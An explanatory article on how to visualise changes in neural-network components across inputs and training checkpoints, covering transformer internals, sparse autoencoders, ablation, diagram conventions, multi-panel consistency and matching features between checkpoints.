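# Visualising how the internal components of neural networks change across inputs and training

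## The parts of a network and the two ways they can change

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the program's outputs fit the training data. Nobody decides what the intermediate steps of the computation should be. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out those steps afterwards by finding out what each part of the network does. Its researchers rely a good deal on pictures, such as heat maps, scatter plots, timelines, and diagrams with boxes and arrows.

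Many of these pictures show change, which can mean two different things. A part of a network produces different numbers on different inputs, and training alters the part itself. The two can look identical in a picture, since both appear as a colour, height or position that differs between two panels.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's work into decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do and checking those descriptions. Visualising change has to start with decomposition, because showing change means tracking specific parts. A component is any internal part of a network that a picture shows separately. The obvious candidates come from the network's architecture, which for language models is usually the transformer.

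### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it predicts the next token. An embedding table first gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each consisting of an attention block followed by an MLP block. Each block takes the running vector as input and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising function turns the scores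 into probabilities.

For the token at position $i$, one layer does the following, leaving out a step that rescales vectors before each block:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads in the first equation move information from some token positions to others. For position $i$, a head computes a set of attention weights $a_{i,j}$ over that position and the earlier ones, which sum to one. The head's output is $\sum_j a_{i,j}\,W x_j$, where the matrix $W$ determines what it copies and the attention weights determine where it copies from. The head computes attention weights afresh for every text, unlike the network's ordinary weights, which are fixed by training. A line between two words in a plot of attention can therefore thicken or vanish from one sentence to the next even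 though the network has not changed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that a heat map of attention weights ignores the size of the vectors $Wx_j$, so a position with a bright cell may contribute very little to the head's output.

The MLP block processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its own output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. More generally, an activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a particular input.

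Neurons have one advantage over the coordinates of the residual stream as things to plot. Every operation that reads the stream or adds to it is linear, again setting the rescaling aside, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices around it to match, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour and different numbers in every coordinate. A plot of "dimension 300 of the residual stream" therefore shows something close to an accident of bookkeeping. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually and rules out such rotations, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons mean something. (The contrast is a matter of degree. The *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* adds that number formats and the common training algorithm Adam favour the standard coordinates slightly everywhere.)

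### Why one neuron is often not one thing

Most neurons in language models do not respond to just one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a diagram shows that neuron as active, the reader cannot tell which of the four was in the text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads have the same problem.

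The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. One motivation for the idea comes from Elhage (2022), who observes in *Toy Models of Superposition* that large language models can supply facts about little-known people, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons.

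*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this packing. Three features are each assigned a unit vector in a plane, with the vectors at 120° to one another, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the stored vector is $t$ times the first direction, and its dot products with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer exactly, so two numbers can represent three features. But if all three are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were there. The scheme is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together. It also makes mixed neurons unavoidable, because with two neurons and three features, at least one neuron must help represent more than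 one feature.

However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two orthogonal feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, equally common, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on that objective therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, for reasons unrelated to superposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, are accordingly careful to call superposition one hypothesised cause of neurons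 responding to several features.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If the meaningful units are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its basic form, which Bricken and colleagues used, fits on one line:

$$\text{loss}(x)=\Big\|\,x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\,\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x)=\max\big(0,\;e_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big)$$

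Here $x$ is the vector of activations at one place in the network for one token. The right-hand formula is the encoder, which computes how active each feature is. The sum $b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$ is the decoder, which approximately reconstructs $x$, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The term with $\lambda$ penalises total activity and pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Each $d_i$ has length one because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors and trying dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Later designs produce sparsity in other ways. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps a preset number of the largest activations.

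SAE features are often far easier to name than neurons, and many pictures of networks now use them as components. But the features depend partly on how researchers train the SAE. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of features in a picture does not measure how many things the network represents. They also choose the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat data had them. The SAE's reconstruction also leaves things out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

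*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The ordinary SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting a property of the text from a single feature in only 21 of 30, and at changing the network's output by editing features in only 20 of 30. Each comparison used three seeds (runs with different random choices), so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. Still, the partly random SAEs should not score so close to the ordinary ones if a good score required finding the directions the network uses.

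### One neuron, two kinds of change

Training sets the weights; an input then sets the activations. The difference is easiest to see in a single neuron with two inputs, whose activation is $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$. Suppose that at some point in training its weights are $w=(2,-1)$, and that later training moves them to $w=(0,1)$. A saved copy of the weights at one such moment is a checkpoint. On three inputs the neuron gives:

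| | input (1, 0) | input (0, 1) | input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier checkpoint, w = (2, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| later checkpoint, w = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Moving along a row changes only the input, while moving down a column changes only the neuron's weights. A diagonal move changes both, as when the value falls from 2 for input (1, 0) at the earlier checkpoint to 1 for input (0, 1) at the later one. This drop of 1 can't be divided uniquely between the two causes, because the split depends on which change is made first. Changing the weights first attributes −2 to training and +1 to the input, while changing the input first swaps these amounts. A comparison therefore has to vary either the input or the checkpoint and hold the other fixed.

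Comparing a component across checkpoints requires a fixed set of inputs, and that set must be varied enough to expose the change. In the last column of the table, the neuron has the same activation at both checkpoints, although it has changed from detecting the first coordinate to detecting the second. A picture drawn from that input alone would show a stable component.

A neuron's activation on a fixed text can also change during training when its own weights do not. In a deep network, earlier layers produce the vector $x$ that reaches the neuron, and training changes those layers too. If $w$ stays at $(2,-1)$ but the earlier layers now turn a given sentence into (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), the neuron's activation on that sentence falls from 2 to 0. With the text fixed, a changed activation therefore shows only that something changed at or before the neuron. To find out whether the neuron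 itself changed, one would have to give both versions of it the same vector. The scale of activations can mislead too, because doubling the input weights of a neuron like this one and halving its output vector doubles its activations but leaves the block's output unchanged.

### Ablation and patching

Activations show when a component is active, but only an intervention shows whether the rest of the network depends on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, or to its average over a set of inputs, and then running the rest of the network. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. One saves an MLP block's output on the Louvre prompt, inserts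 it into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are in English and state a location, so patching changes the scores only for components that deal with the difference between the landmarks.

A neuron can respond strongly to an input yet have little effect on the model's performance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

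The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. At the earlier checkpoint in the table, zero ablation changes nothing on input (0, 1) because the neuron is already inactive, but inserting its average over the three inputs sets its activation to 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary, and that averages and swapped-in activations delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. In some networks, another head takes over when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a bar chart of ablation effects would show the original head at roughly 30% of its normal contribution.

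### What a picture of change has to state

A reader needs to know which component the picture shows, precisely enough to find it again. For a neuron, that means its layer and number. For an SAE feature, it also means the autoencoder, because a different autoencoder would split the same activations into different features. A picture that spans several checkpoints also needs either a rule for matching components between checkpoints or a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once.

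The caption also needs to state what was measured, because a component's activation, the length of its weight vector, its ablation effect and its estimated influence along an arrow in an attribution graph can change in different directions. It should also state what varies between the panels and what stays fixed. The caption "neuron 212 becomes more active during training" could describe a change in the neuron or only in the text. "Mean activation of neuron 212 in layer 6, over the same 1,000 sentences, at steps 10,000 and 20,000 of one training run" makes clear that the text stayed the same.

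## What boxes, arrows, positions and colours stand for

An arrow between two boxes can mean that two parts of the network are connected, that one calculation runs before another, or that one part affected another when the network processed a particular sentence. Readers can confuse these meanings even when the picture has a good caption. Reading the network's code is enough to check whether two parts are connected, but finding out whether one affected the other takes an experiment.

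### Four kinds of picture

An architecture diagram shows a network's parts and the wiring between them. It is the same for every input. It is also the same at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialised network, because training changes the weights but not the wiring. The diagram alone therefore can't show changes across inputs or training, although it often serves as the background for drawings that do.

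A computational graph shows the operations that run on an input and the numbers that pass between them. For a text of five tokens, a fully drawn graph has five copies of each MLP block, all using the same weights. A longer text gives a larger graph, but in an ordinary transformer, two texts with the same number of tokens give the same graph.

An influence graph shows which components mattered on one input. Its arrows show the estimated effect of one component on another. Attribution graphs are the main example. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes such graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Their circles are units that stand in for the MLP blocks, and their triangles are units that stand in for attention.

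A projection is a scatter plot in which closeness stands for similarity. Each dot is an activation vector or a component, and a program computes the positions from the data. The section on maps covers how far to trust the distances.

| | Box or dot | Arrow | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture diagram | a part of the network | one part's output is another part's input | order of layers, otherwise the author's choice | usually the type of part, sometimes decoration |
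| Computational graph | one operation, run once | numbers passed on | order of calculation | usually the type of operation |
| Influence graph | a component active on this input | estimated effect on this input | usually layer and token position | often the sign of an effect, or a group |
| Projection | an activation vector or a component | usually none | approximate similarity | a category or a measured value |

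Someone who mistakes influence graphs for architecture diagrams will think that a connection has disappeared when an arrow is missing. Suppose an early head A has an estimated effect of 3.0 on a later head B for one sentence and 0.01 for another, and the software leaves out arrows below 0.1. Only the first sentence's influence graph has an arrow from A to B, but B receives the residual stream that A adds to in both cases. The opposite mistake is to take an arrow in an architecture diagram as evidence that one part affects another, when it shows only that an effect is possible.

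Position causes a similar problem. Heads 3 and 4 of a layer sit side by side in an architecture diagram because of their numbers. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and order doesn't matter in a sum, so renumbering the heads and moving their weights with them would not change the network's behaviour. Neighbouring heads in such a diagram are therefore no more likely to be similar than distant ones, whereas neighbouring dots in a projection probably are similar.

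Repeated boxes are easy to miscount. Five MLP boxes in a row may stand for five components, or for one component that runs at five token positions. In the second case, all five boxes share one set of weights, so training cannot change the weights of only the third box, although the activations can differ from box to box.

### One attention layer drawn three ways

The same part of a network can also look quite different from one drawing to the next. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is one example. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) describes a version whose residual stream has 768 dimensions and whose attention layers each have 12 heads that each work with 64 numbers per token.

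The usual drawing, **stacked blocks**, has a box marked "attention" with arrows going in and out, and a thin line that bypasses the box and rejoins the output at a plus sign. A more detailed version shows the 12 heads side by side inside the box. Their results, 64 numbers each, are joined end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, which is then multiplied by a large output matrix. The drawing makes the order of operations easy to follow and is close to how the code runs, since one large multiplication is efficient. But that multiplication mixes the 12 contributions, so the drawing doesn't show what a single head added.

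The mixing is only a matter of presentation. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut the output matrix $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and get the same result as a sum:

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r_1\\ \vdots\\ r_{12}\end{bmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h\, r_h$$

Here $r_h$ is the result from head $h$. For example, if two heads have results 2 and 3, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), multiplying the matrix by the stacked vector (2, 3) gives (5, 3). Multiplying each head's result by its own column gives (2, 0) and (3, 3), which also add up to (5, 3).

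The thin bypass line can also be misread. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick writes that he long thought it meant a little of the input gets mixed back into the output. The line actually carries the whole input, and the box supplies an adjustment to that input. His mistake is understandable because the drawing shows a large box in the main path and a thin line off to one side.

**Components around a residual stream.** The alternative drawing makes the bypass line the main path, running straight from the network's input to its output. Each head sits beside the line, with one arrow coming from it and one going back. This makes it clear that the heads act separately, and that a component in a late layer can use what a head in a much earlier layer added. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between two components with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output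 weights and the later component's input weights. In the small example, a later neuron with input weights (0, 1) gets 0 from the head that adds (2, 0) and 3 from the head that adds (3, 3). The arrows are the same in both cases, so the drawing shows the network's architecture but not how strongly one component influences another.

It leaves out several other things. One line usually stands for a whole row of residual streams, one per token, so it doesn't show attention heads moving information between them. The line also stands for a sum of many vectors. For a text of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, McCormick counts about 8 million vectors from the attention heads alone, though many will have weights close to zero. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some heads and neurons clear information out by adding its negative, whereas arrows into the line suggest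 that components only put information in.

Normalisation is also missing. McCormick notes that a complete drawing would place normalisation blocks on top of the stream, interrupting it. These blocks rescale the whole vector, so a large addition by one head reduces what the next component receives from all the others. He considers this minor for the general picture but important for anyone measuring what is in the stream.

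Taylor uses **graphical tensor notation**, which Roger Penrose introduced in physics in 1971. A tensor, here just an array of numbers, appears as a shape with one line, or leg, for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Joining a matrix to a vector leaves one leg free, which shows that the result is another vector.

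In this notation the residual stream is a shape with two legs, one for the position in the text and one for the 768 dimensions. The dimension leg runs into a matrix $W_V$, which reduces 768 numbers to 64, and then into $W_O$, which expands them to 768 again. The position leg runs into the table of attention weights $A$. A further leg links the 12 heads, and Taylor shows that one can replace it with a sum of 12 separate drawings, which is the equation above in graphical form. Written out, the layer adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

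$$\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\;W_O^h W_V^h\;x_j$$

The matrices $W_O^h$ and $W_V^h$ have no position subscript because each head applies the same weights at every token. The drawing shows this by connecting the matrices only to the dimension leg. The same is true of the matrices in the MLP blocks. Taylor points out that the attention table is the only part of the network that acts on the position leg, which is why only attention can move information between tokens. At GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, a linear layer that could mix any positions and dimensions would need a table of $(1{,}024\times 768)^2$ entries, or about 618 billion. A head needs far fewer because it combines a 1,024 × 1,024 table of attention weights with a 768 × 768 matrix of limited rank.

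The notation comes from a setting with only linear operations, so Taylor adds a bubble around everything that has to be calculated before a nonlinear function can be applied. Attention weights come from a nonlinear step, but he often "freezes" them, treating $A$ as a fixed table of numbers, which makes the rest of the layer linear and easy to rearrange. A frozen drawing is valid only for the text that produced the table, although it looks like a general description of the layer. The shapes also don't show magnitude, so a head whose weights are all close to zero looks the same as one that dominates the layer.

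The residual-stream drawing is probably the most useful of the three for showing what one head contributes. Tensor notation is better for checking which weights the network reuses and which operations mix tokens, and stacked blocks match the code most closely.

### How researchers drew networks around 2020

Three studies by Guy Clarke Marshall, André Freitas and Caroline Jay suggest that, at least around 2020, authors didn't use notations in a standard way. Readers could cope with several notations if each had a standard use.

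*How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2020) reports interviews of about an hour each with twelve people who worked on AI, mostly doctoral students and postdocs in language processing. The participants commented on six diagrams from 2019 conference papers and sorted cards naming the tasks for which they used diagrams. They agreed very little about which tasks mattered most (Fleiss' kappa of 0.121) or which diagrams they liked (0.094). A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

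Participants disagreed about how to read a vector drawn as a column of circles, which is a common way to draw one. Two took four circles to mean that the vector has four numbers, and one of them said, "If you have four, it means you have four." Five thought the number of circles was arbitrary, though one of them also said they would check the text. The other three were unsure or would have checked the text. Ten participants complained that the field had no standard visual language. The study's proposed guidelines include using exact counts with care, keeping one type of arrow for the flow of information, and using colour only to show grouping.

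The study shows that experienced readers disagreed about what the marks meant, but it has clear limits. The research team already knew all the participants, who saw the diagrams without the accompanying papers, and nobody checked whether their interpretations were correct. The study doesn't show how often a diagram misleads someone who has the whole paper.

*Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) examined a broader sample of 40 diagrams, taken from 114 randomly chosen papers presented at language-processing and machine-learning conferences between 2016 and 2018. One annotator coded each diagram for 24 features of content and 45 of visual style. Directional arrows appeared in 92.5% of the diagrams and dotted arrows in 42.5%, while 52.5% did not indicate dimensions. No two diagrams had the same set of visual features, but with 45 features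 an exact match would be rare even in a field with fairly stable habits. A stronger sign of missing conventions is that none of the 40 used an existing formal diagram language, such as software engineers' UML notation.

In *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) openly speculate that no convention had formed because authors prioritise different things, including the operations, the shape of the data, the code, and whatever is new in the paper. They also observe that adding an example input turns a diagram of a model into a diagram of one run, yet readers still take it as a diagram of the model. This does little harm in an architecture diagram, but in an influence graph used for interpretability, with an input sentence printed along the bottom, the arrows may hold only for that sentence.

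The diagrams in the interviews and the corpus predate the residual-stream drawing of 2021, which has since become familiar in interpretability. Recent drawings still run in different directions. Taylor's labelled diagram of GPT-2 has the input at the top, whereas McCormick's drawing of an attention head runs from bottom to top. The triangles and circles that Lin and colleagues describe are the convention of one website. These examples are reason enough to include a key, though they are too few to count as a survey.

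### Rules for several panels at once

Eight of the twelve interviewees wanted more than one diagram of a system, usually an overview plus details of particular parts. Pictures of change also nearly always need several panels, and a mark must mean the same thing in every panel. In *An Empirical Guide for Visualization Consistency in Multiple Coordinated Views*, Tan, Lai and colleagues (2023) suggest that inconsistencies arise because designers make each view for its own purpose and think too little about how the views relate.

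In *Keeping Multiple Views Consistent*, Qu and Hullman (2017) propose encoding the same data in the same way and different data in different ways. They apply these two rules to scales, which convert data values into positions or colours and back again, and derive nine constraints. For example, two charts of the same quantity should have the same axis range, different quantities should have different hues, and a colour that stands for a category in one chart should not stand for something else in another.

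They tried the constraints on ten users of Tableau, a program for making charts. The participants explored a dataset in one session and prepared their charts for publication in a second. Between sessions, the experimenter checked the charts by hand and wrote warnings, which the participants believed came from an automatic tool. One participant, for example, had drawn prices on three axes that ended at 600, 900 and 6,000. Participants revised their charts in response to some warnings and defended the inconsistency in response to others. *Semantic Snapping for Guided Multi-View Visualization Design* (Kristiansen, Garrison and Bruckner, 2021) summarises the result as users mostly following the two general rules without knowing them. The study gives evidence about what chart makers find reasonable, but it did not test whether readers understood the consistent charts better.

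The rules also depend on what counts as the same data, which Qu and Hullman call an unsolved problem. In their study, they treated the average of a quantity as the same quantity, but its variance or rank as a different one. On that basis, a head's attention weight on one text and its average attention weight over a thousand texts should share a scale, but its ablation effect should have a different one. The next section deals with the separate problem of deciding whether a head at two checkpoints is the same head.

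Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, offer a more general test, which asks how a picture responds when something changes. Let $\alpha$ be a change in the data and $\omega$ the resulting change in the picture. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two ways of storing the data in a computer, and $v$ the method that draws what is stored. Then:

$$v\circ r_2\circ\alpha=\omega\circ v\circ r_1$$

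Each side is read from right to left, so the equation means that changing the data and then drawing it gives the same picture as drawing the original data and then applying $\omega$. Three principles follow from asking which pairs of $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are acceptable.

Representation invariance means that the same data should produce the same picture, however the computer stores them. As with a neuron's input and output weights, doubling every entry of a head's matrix $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged, but it changes a heat map of $W_V$. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call this kind of change a hallucinator. A heat map of the product $W_O W_V$ would stay the same.

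Conversely, unambiguous depiction means that different data should give different pictures. A confuser is a change in the data that leaves the picture unchanged. For example, if a neuron starts responding to different texts but its average activation stays the same, a bar chart of average activation will not show the change.

Correspondence means that an important change in the data should produce a noticeable and fitting change in the picture, and a trivial one should not. Kindlmann and Scheidegger illustrate this by adding a few edges to a directed graph without changing the order of its nodes. An automatic force-directed layout rearranges the whole graph, but a layout that uses height for a node's rank keeps the nodes in place. An influence graph can fail in the same way when one weak new arrow shifts every node. Tying each node to its layer and token position prevents this. Correspondence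 is also a reason to use opposing colours for positive and negative effects, so that reversing the sign of an effect reverses its colour.

Kristiansen and colleagues adapt these terms to pairs of charts and build a tool that looks for conflicts. If two charts use red for different data, the tool flags a confuser and offers to change one of them. If two charts show the same data differently, it flags a hallucinator and offers to make them match. The user decides whether to accept each change, since some inconsistencies are deliberate.

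### One attention head in three panels

Suppose a figure follows one head, the third in layer 5, through training. The left and middle panels are heat maps of its attention weights on the sentence "The cat sat down", at steps 10,000 and 20,000. The right panel is a line chart of its ablation effect at every saved checkpoint. For the last token, the attention weights are:

| Attention from "down" to | The | cat | sat | down |
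|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| step 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Plotting software often scales the colours of each heat map to that map's largest value. If it does so here, and each panel's largest value is in the table, the cell for "The" gets the darkest shade in both panels, although its weight has doubled. The cell for "cat" falls from 83% of the maximum to 42% and looks much paler, although its weight hasn't changed. A shared scale from 0 to 1 prevents both errors. The tokens should also appear in the same order in both panels.

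An attention head needs the same name in every panel, such as L5H3, with a note on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. If one panel uses "L5H3" and another uses "copying head", readers can't be sure that both labels refer to the same component. A description can appear beside the name and change between panels, because the name still identifies the head.

The head should have its own colour too. If its line in the right panel is orange, its heat maps can have orange frames, and the colour scale for attention weights can run from white to blue. Orange shouldn't also be used for high attention weights or another head's line.

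A head attends only to its own position and earlier ones, so the heat map's cell for attention from "The" to "down" has no value. A weight that rounds to 0.00 is different, because the head could have attended to that token but gave it almost no weight. If both kinds of cell are white, it looks as if the head could have attended to later words. Grey hatching for the unavailable cells and the palest blue for 0.00 distinguish the two.

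The line chart should also distinguish missing measurements from zeros. If nobody saved a checkpoint at step 15,000, the line should have a gap there. Dropping it to zero would suggest that removing the head had no effect at that step, and a continuous line would suggest that the effect was measured there. In an influence graph, a missing arrow may mean an effect of zero, an effect below the cut-off or a connection that nobody tested, so the key should at least state the cut-off.

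### When to break a rule

A shared scale makes panels comparable but shows less detail. Qu and Hullman illustrate this with two charts of horsepower, one for individual cars and one for averages. A common axis up to 240 lets a reader compare the charts directly, but it leaves half of the averages chart empty, because the averages would fit on an axis up to 120.

A shared scale can cause a bigger problem with colour. Suppose one of the head's attention weights doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. On a scale from 0 to 1 with 256 shades, the change is about five shades, which most readers will miss. The shared scale then produces a confuser, which it was supposed to prevent. If the small weights matter to the argument, it is usually best to add a panel showing the later weights minus the earlier ones. The differences are a new quantity, so the panel can have its own range and colours without breaking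 either of Qu and Hullman's general rules. Giving the two original heat maps separate ranges is riskier and would need a warning in the figure itself.

Another option is a shared logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same step in colour, whether from 0.02 to 0.04 or from 0.30 to 0.60. But a logarithmic scale can't show zero, so zeros would need their own mark, distinct from the hatching for absent values.

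Reserved colours run out quickly too. Qu and Hullman found that authors made exceptions when there were too many categories or too few ways of encoding them. GPT-2 has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and nobody can tell that many colours apart. A figure that shows every head can reserve colours for the few under discussion and make the rest grey, as long as the key defines grey as "any other head" and not "inactive".

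## When two views show the same component

The figure in the previous section shows head L5H3 from step 10,000 to step 20,000. The head counts as one component there because its layer and number stayed the same. Researchers also use two other criteria to decide whether components are the same, and the three often give different results.

Two components have the same *address* if they have the same layer and index. They have the same *behaviour* if their activations rise and fall together on the same inputs, which researchers usually measure by correlation:

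$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (u_s-\bar u)(v_s-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (u_s-\bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s (v_s-\bar v)^2}}$$

Here $u_s$ and $v_s$ are the two components' activations on input $s$, and the bars mark averages. Two components have the same *direction* if their weight vectors, or decoder directions for SAE features, point the same way. Cosine similarity measures this as the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Similarity in behaviour and direction is a matter of degree, so both need a cut-off, typically 0.5 or 0.7.

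The two-input neuron from the first section shows that an address can be misleading. The neuron kept its address, but by the other two criteria it became a different neuron. Its weights changed from (2, −1) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two weight vectors is −0.45. Its activations on the three inputs changed from 2, 0 and 1 to 0, 1 and 1, and the correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.87.

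Behaviour and direction can also change independently. If training reverses a neuron's output vector and changes nothing before it, the neuron's activations stay the same but its effect on the residual stream reverses. Conversely, a higher threshold can stop an SAE feature from firing on weak examples without changing its decoder direction. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models and found that the most persistent features came close to their final firing patterns long before their decoder directions settled.

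Cosines also require both vectors to use the same coordinates. Two SAEs trained on one checkpoint share coordinates, but two separately trained language models don't, because a residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network does, as the first section explained. Checkpoints of one run inherit their coordinates from one another, but a low cosine between them could still mean either that one feature moved or that the whole space rotated. Correlation avoids this problem because it needs only the same inputs, but the result may not hold for inputs outside the chosen set.

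### Why addresses mean nothing across seeds

Like the heads of a layer, the neurons of an MLP block can swap places without changing the block's output, as long as each keeps its input weights and output vector. A block with 3,072 neurons therefore has 3,072! (3,072 factorial) equivalent orderings, and the random starting weights determine which one a training run produces. Neuron 212 in one run is no more likely to match neuron 212 in another run than any other neuron in that layer.

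SAEs have the same symmetry. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the rows of an encoder, and the columns of the decoder to match, gives an SAE with the same features under different numbers. So if someone trains a new SAE from fresh random weights at every checkpoint, feature 4,017 in one panel has no particular connection to feature 4,017 in the next.

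Agreement between two SAEs is weaker evidence that they show the same component if both started from the same weights, because the shared start can make their features match. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another team match features between adjacent layers.

### One-to-one matching

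Without usable addresses, researchers pair components by similarity. They compare every component in view A with every component in view B and put the results in a matrix $S$. A one-to-one matching $\pi$ assigns a different column to each row, and the best matching has the largest total:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Trying every matching is impossible for thousands of features, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. A case with three features at each of two checkpoints is small enough to work by hand. The entries are correlations:

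| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

There are six possible matchings. The best one pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.9. The second-best one swaps the partners of A1 and A2 and totals 1.3.

A full matching has to pair A3 with something, so it pairs A3 with B3 even though the two are not very similar. Researchers therefore discard pairs whose correlation is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the value that Stecher and colleagues use, A3 "dies" and B3 is "born". With a cut-off of 0.25, the pair counts as one "stable" feature. A timeline would then show an unbroken line instead of a death and a birth, although the network and the correlations are the same.

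A2 is matched with B2, at a similarity of 0.7, even though it is more similar to B1, at 0.8, because B1 is already paired with A1. A1 and A2 may have merged into B1, leaving B2 with what remains of A2's earlier function. Three parallel lines on a timeline would not show this. One could test for a merger by checking whether B1 fires both on inputs that used to activate only A1 and on inputs that used to activate only A2.

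Because the algorithm maximises the total similarity, it can separate the most similar pair in the matrix. Suppose the similarity of A2 and B2 were 0.05 instead of 0.7. The original matching would then total 1.25, so the algorithm would instead pair A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which still totals 1.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, A1 would now "die", even though its similarity to B1 is still 0.9 and neither component has changed.

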